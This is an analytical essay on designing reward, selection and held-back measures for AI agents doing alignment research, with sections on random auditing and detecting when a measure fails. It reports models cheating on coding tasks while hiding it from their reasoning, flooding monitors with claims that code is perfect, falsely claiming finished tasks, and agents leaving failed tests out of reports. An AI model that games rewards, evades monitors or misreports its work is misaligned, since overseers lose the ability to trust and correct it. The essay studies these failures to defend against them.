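Agents need thousands of scores to learn from, so a measure used as a reward has to be fast and inexpensive to run. It should also be hard to raise without doing good work, and the company must be able to do without it as an independent check. Measures for selection can be slower, because they only apply to finished work. The measures the company holds back should differ from the rest as much as possible, with different data and different judges.

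| Task | Reward agents for | Select with | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Progress on several honesty benchmarks at once | A hidden benchmark and a check on usefulness | Simulated conversations with a separate AI judge |
| Ranking proposals | Accurate forecasts of experiments with known results | Experts' separate grades for the question and the design | Blind reviews of a random sample of completed projects, including some with low grades |
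| Safety assessment | Accurate forecasts of linked events with known answers | Nothing | Flaws that another team planted in the evidence, and outside review |

The first row is close to what Anthropic did in August. The company should not select among safety assessments. If it asked for five and kept one, it would be tempted to keep the one that let it release the model.

Researchers disagree about how many measures of alignment should be used as training rewards. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively argues for using more. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Developers already reward models for outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, and the post considers the resulting models honest and helpful in most contexts. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of current alignment methods, who argues that training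 against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad ones that are harder to detect. In an OpenAI experiment that supports his view, researchers trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it if a monitor saw cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

Both sides could be right about different measures. The post cites a few results suggesting that training against strong and diverse enough measures may be safe. A reasonable compromise for the company is to reward good behaviour on several benchmarks and keep the written reasoning of both the agents and the model out of the reward.

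### The cost of trying again

Selection can be expensive. In the earlier example, only 18 of every 100 models passed the test, and half of those were aligned. At that rate, the developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one pass. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* notes that a developer with a budget for only one or two attempts has more reason to use the test in training.

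The same post notes that each failure should also make the developer less confident in its remaining ideas. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that a fifth of its ideas work and that none do. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If nine models fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only about 21%, because nine failures suggest that none of the ideas work and that the tenth model passed by luck. Anyone who reports that a model passed a test should therefore also report how many models failed it first.

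### Keeping a reserved measure independent

A measure can stop working even if nobody trains on it. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 study from Aether Research, trained a small open model on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. The reward included a penalty whenever one detector flagged the answer as suspicious. The researchers then checked whether other detectors, not used in training, could still distinguish cheating from honest solutions.

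The study used four AI monitors, two running on a weak model and two on a stronger one, and two probes. The probes tested for signs of deception in the internal activity of a copy of the original model as it read the text. Because that copy was frozen, any change in the probes' accuracy came from the text.

Training against a probe made all the AI monitors worse at telling cheats from honest work, and training against the weak monitors made the probes worse. In one run, the model learned to repeat hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which completely fooled the weak monitors. The stronger monitor that read both reasoning and code still rated the cheats as suspicious, but it began to rate honest solutions as suspicious too, because the model praised those in the same way. At the start, this monitor rated a random cheat as more suspicious than a random honest solution 99.6% of the time,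 but by the end this had fallen to 81%.

The study used one model and one type of problem, and many of its estimates have wide error bars. It also found that the model rarely fooled the stronger monitors. Sometimes cheats looked less suspicious than before but still more suspicious than honest work, and a developer could catch these by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm.

The company in the example could run a similar trial before its main programme. It would train a small model on the honesty benchmarks, then check whether the reserved conversations still separated models known to be honest from models known to lie.

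It is harder to decide when to look at a reserved measure. The detectors in the Aether study got worse gradually, so checking them several times during training would catch a decline earlier. But if the team adjusts the training after each check, it is selecting on the reserved measure. One solution is for someone outside the team to see the results and decide only whether training should continue, using a rule everyone agreed on in advance.

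Developers can also train on a reserved measure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on examples that superficially resemble honeypots (tests that offer a model a chance to misbehave) may teach the model to recognise tests. Developers should therefore compare their training data with their reserved tests and avoid generating both in the same way.

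### Training on easier tasks

The company cannot reward agents for a correct safety assessment, because nobody knows the right answer. It could instead train them on a related task with known answers and rely on the skill to carry over. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task the training proxy and the intended one the true task. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

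The case for this approach is that both tasks seem to need the same understanding. An agent that can predict many honesty tests may have learned what makes models lie. Its rewards also come from real results, so it does not learn to exploit reviewers' blind spots. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote the post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), expects developers to do something similar. In the discussion of that post, Clymer describes training agents mainly on automatically generated tasks with known answers, with a little scalable oversight at the end.

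Bowkis and colleagues object that predicting the results of honesty tests only teaches an agent how models behave in those tests. If the tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent may never learn about it. Without grading the true task, the developer also can't measure how well the skill carries over to it.

Yudkowsky put a related objection to Clymer. If a funder's judges give every essay prize to someone who reassures them, he asked, how could the funder use their verdicts to train an AI that would say the funder was wrong? Clymer proposed proceeding in small steps. An AI that can do three months of a top researcher's work would help build and check one that can do six months' work, and so on. Errors could build up, but each system could look for them. Another commenter replied that many problems can't be divided among workers with only a few months each, and that combining safe parts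 does not generally produce a safe whole. Clymer agreed that this particular scheme was probably far from the best.

Yudkowsky's example is a strong argument against training on flawed judgements, but a weaker one against training on tasks with real answers, where the main uncertainty is whether the skill carries over.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly indirect, but it suggests that skills carry over to similar tasks more reliably than to tasks that are harder to grade. The model that Wen, Si and colleagues trained on published comparisons of research methods did worse on pairs that included an unpublished idea. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen since late 2024, perhaps because general training improves models' judgement of arguments, or perhaps because developers trained on similar material. Bowkis and colleagues give an explanation like the second one for writing,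 which has no clear right answers but is easy for people to judge. They think models write well because people or AI systems gave them feedback on similar tasks, so good writing is little evidence that skills transfer from tasks with clear answers.

Other results are more discouraging. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Training had not reliably taught these models to admit when they couldn't do something, and a safety assessment may depend on such admissions. But impossible tasks are an extreme case, and newer models may behave better. In the SnyderBench study, models overtook a leading political scientist at designing studies but not at choosing questions.

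None of these studies trained agents on an easy task and then tested their judgement about whether a model was safe. Bowkis and colleagues propose a closer test. A developer could train copies of an older model on different easy tasks, such as forecasting the results of experiments and finding planted errors. It would then compare the copies' judgements about research completed after the model's training data ended. An older model is useful because more such research exists.

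Nobody can safely test how a model would act with a real chance to do catastrophic harm, so even a good result would not solve the problem that Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "generalization without room for mistakes". The company can use forecasting tasks to train agents that help with its safety assessment, but people should make the final judgement.

### Auditing at random

The company can't carefully check everything its agents produce, but it can check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of outputs are flawed, a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the flaws, and the reviewer checks *n* outputs, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

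1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of outputs are flawed and the reviewer catches half of them. Each check then has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, and 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Now suppose training teaches the agents to make only the kinds of mistake that reviewers catch 5% of the time. The share of flawed outputs is still 2%, but the chance of finding any flaw in 100 checks falls to about 10%.

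| | Reviewer catches 50% of flaws | Reviewer catches 5% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw in 100 checks | 63% | 10% |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| Highest flaw rate consistent with 100 clean checks | 6% | 59% |

The last row uses a 95% confidence limit. If the reviewer catches only 5% of flaws and finds none in 100 checks, more than half of the agents' outputs could still be flawed.

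Better reviewing can therefore help more than a bigger sample. A hundred careful checks that each catch half of the flaws are as likely to find one as a thousand quick checks that each catch 5%. The careful check is the better use of a reviewer's time if it takes less than ten times as long as the quick one.

The company also needs to know what share of flaws its reviewers catch. *Calibrating alignment evals* proposes planting known faults and counting how many an evaluation detects. Without that number, a 97% pass rate is hard to interpret. If there are no false alarms, the true failure rate is about 3% when the evaluation detects 99% of failures, but 5% when it detects 60%. Reviewers may catch planted faults more easily than the ones that survive training, so the company should also plant copies of real mistakes that earlier reviewers missed.

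The sample should be random because the most worrying flaws are in work that does not look suspicious. For the benchmark task, the company can sample from hundreds of methods. The safety assessment is a single document, so the company can sample from the experiments behind it and separately check every result that the conclusion depends heavily on. When an audit finds a flaw, someone should search the remaining outputs for the same mistake. The company should not use audit results as a reward, because agents would then learn to make mistakes that the auditors also miss.

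### Looking at how agents did the work

The company can also examine how its agents reached their conclusions, especially where people can't judge the output well.

An agent's record can reveal problems that don't appear in the finished paper. Suppose the safety assessment cites eight honesty tests, all of which the model passed. The record might show that the agents ran twenty tests and left out the failures. Epoch AI found agents similarly leaving repeated training runs out of their reports. Knowing how the agents were trained also helps reviewers decide where to look. For example, if the company rewarded the agents for getting reviewers' approval, reviewers should concentrate on the kinds of mistake they have missed before.

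Evidence about an AI system's motives could give people a reason to trust work that nobody can check. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of a tool that could show what a system was trying to do. If it showed that the system was trying its hardest to produce good research, people would have a reason to trust the results. Weaker tools that only ruled out some kinds of deception would also help. Clymer argues that if a new task is only slightly different from tasks a system has done well, the main reason to expect its behaviour to change dramatically is that it was faking before. Evidence that it was not faking therefore makes its work on the new task more trustworthy.

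But an agent can try its hardest and still be wrong, so the company also needs evidence that its agents are competent at the task.

Written reasoning can also become misleading when the developer rewards only final outputs and never grades the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the reasoning comes before the output and influences it, training can reinforce safe-looking reasoning that makes a safe-looking output more likely.

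OpenAI had to investigate this kind of damage after some of its graders accidentally saw models' reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and that a score for how much the reasoning reveals stayed fairly constant. For one model, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and found no effect on that score. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage because it rules out a huge effect, though it is less reassuring about small ones.

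Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals is less likely than bad behaviour to convince people to take strong and expensive action. Such evidence could still help researchers compare ways of removing misalignment, but a company that uses an internals-based detector for this is no longer holding that detector back.

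One of Clymer's critics raised the more basic difficulty that developers who train against a warning sign mostly can't tell whether they have removed the problem or only the sign. Clymer suggested using one detection tool to check whether training against another had worked. The Aether study shows that this works only if the checking tool stays accurate, which the developer has to test separately.

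### When to replace a measure

If the agents' scores on the honesty benchmarks keep rising but the model lies just as often in the reserved conversations, the benchmarks have probably stopped measuring honesty, or at least the kind that the conversations test.

The company may be able to notice this earlier by scoring a random sample of training methods on both measures every month. With 50 methods in each sample, a fall in the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 would probably not be due to chance, but a fall to 0.45 easily could be. The sample should not include only the best methods, because two good measures can disagree about those.

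Other signs don't need a second score. Reviewers may catch fewer planted flaws than they used to, or a monitor may rate honest work as suspicious as cheating. Nearly every method may pass a test, which makes the test useless for choosing between them. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* recommends tracking how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its behaviour, and relying on that reasoning less if it becomes less revealing. Possible causes of such a decline include penalties for long reasoning and new kinds of model that do not write their reasoning down.

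When the benchmarks and the reserved conversations disagree, the reserved conversations may be at fault. The company can test both measures on models it knows are honest and on models with planted flaws. If the benchmarks have failed, it should stop rewarding agents for their scores on them, write new ones, and recheck any method it has chosen since the two measures last agreed. If the reserved conversations have failed, it needs a new reserved measure before it continues training.

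The company may also want to add the reserved conversations to the reward, since they revealed a problem that the benchmarks missed. It should do this only if it has another independent measure to hold back in their place.

The completed projects may show that experts' grades of the proposals no longer predict which ideas work, and the company can then change the graders or the questions they answer. The safety assessment is harder, because the company may not discover a wrong estimate in time. The company should therefore review the forecasting tasks and planted flaws before each new model, especially if the model has gained an ability that earlier assessments assumed it lacked.
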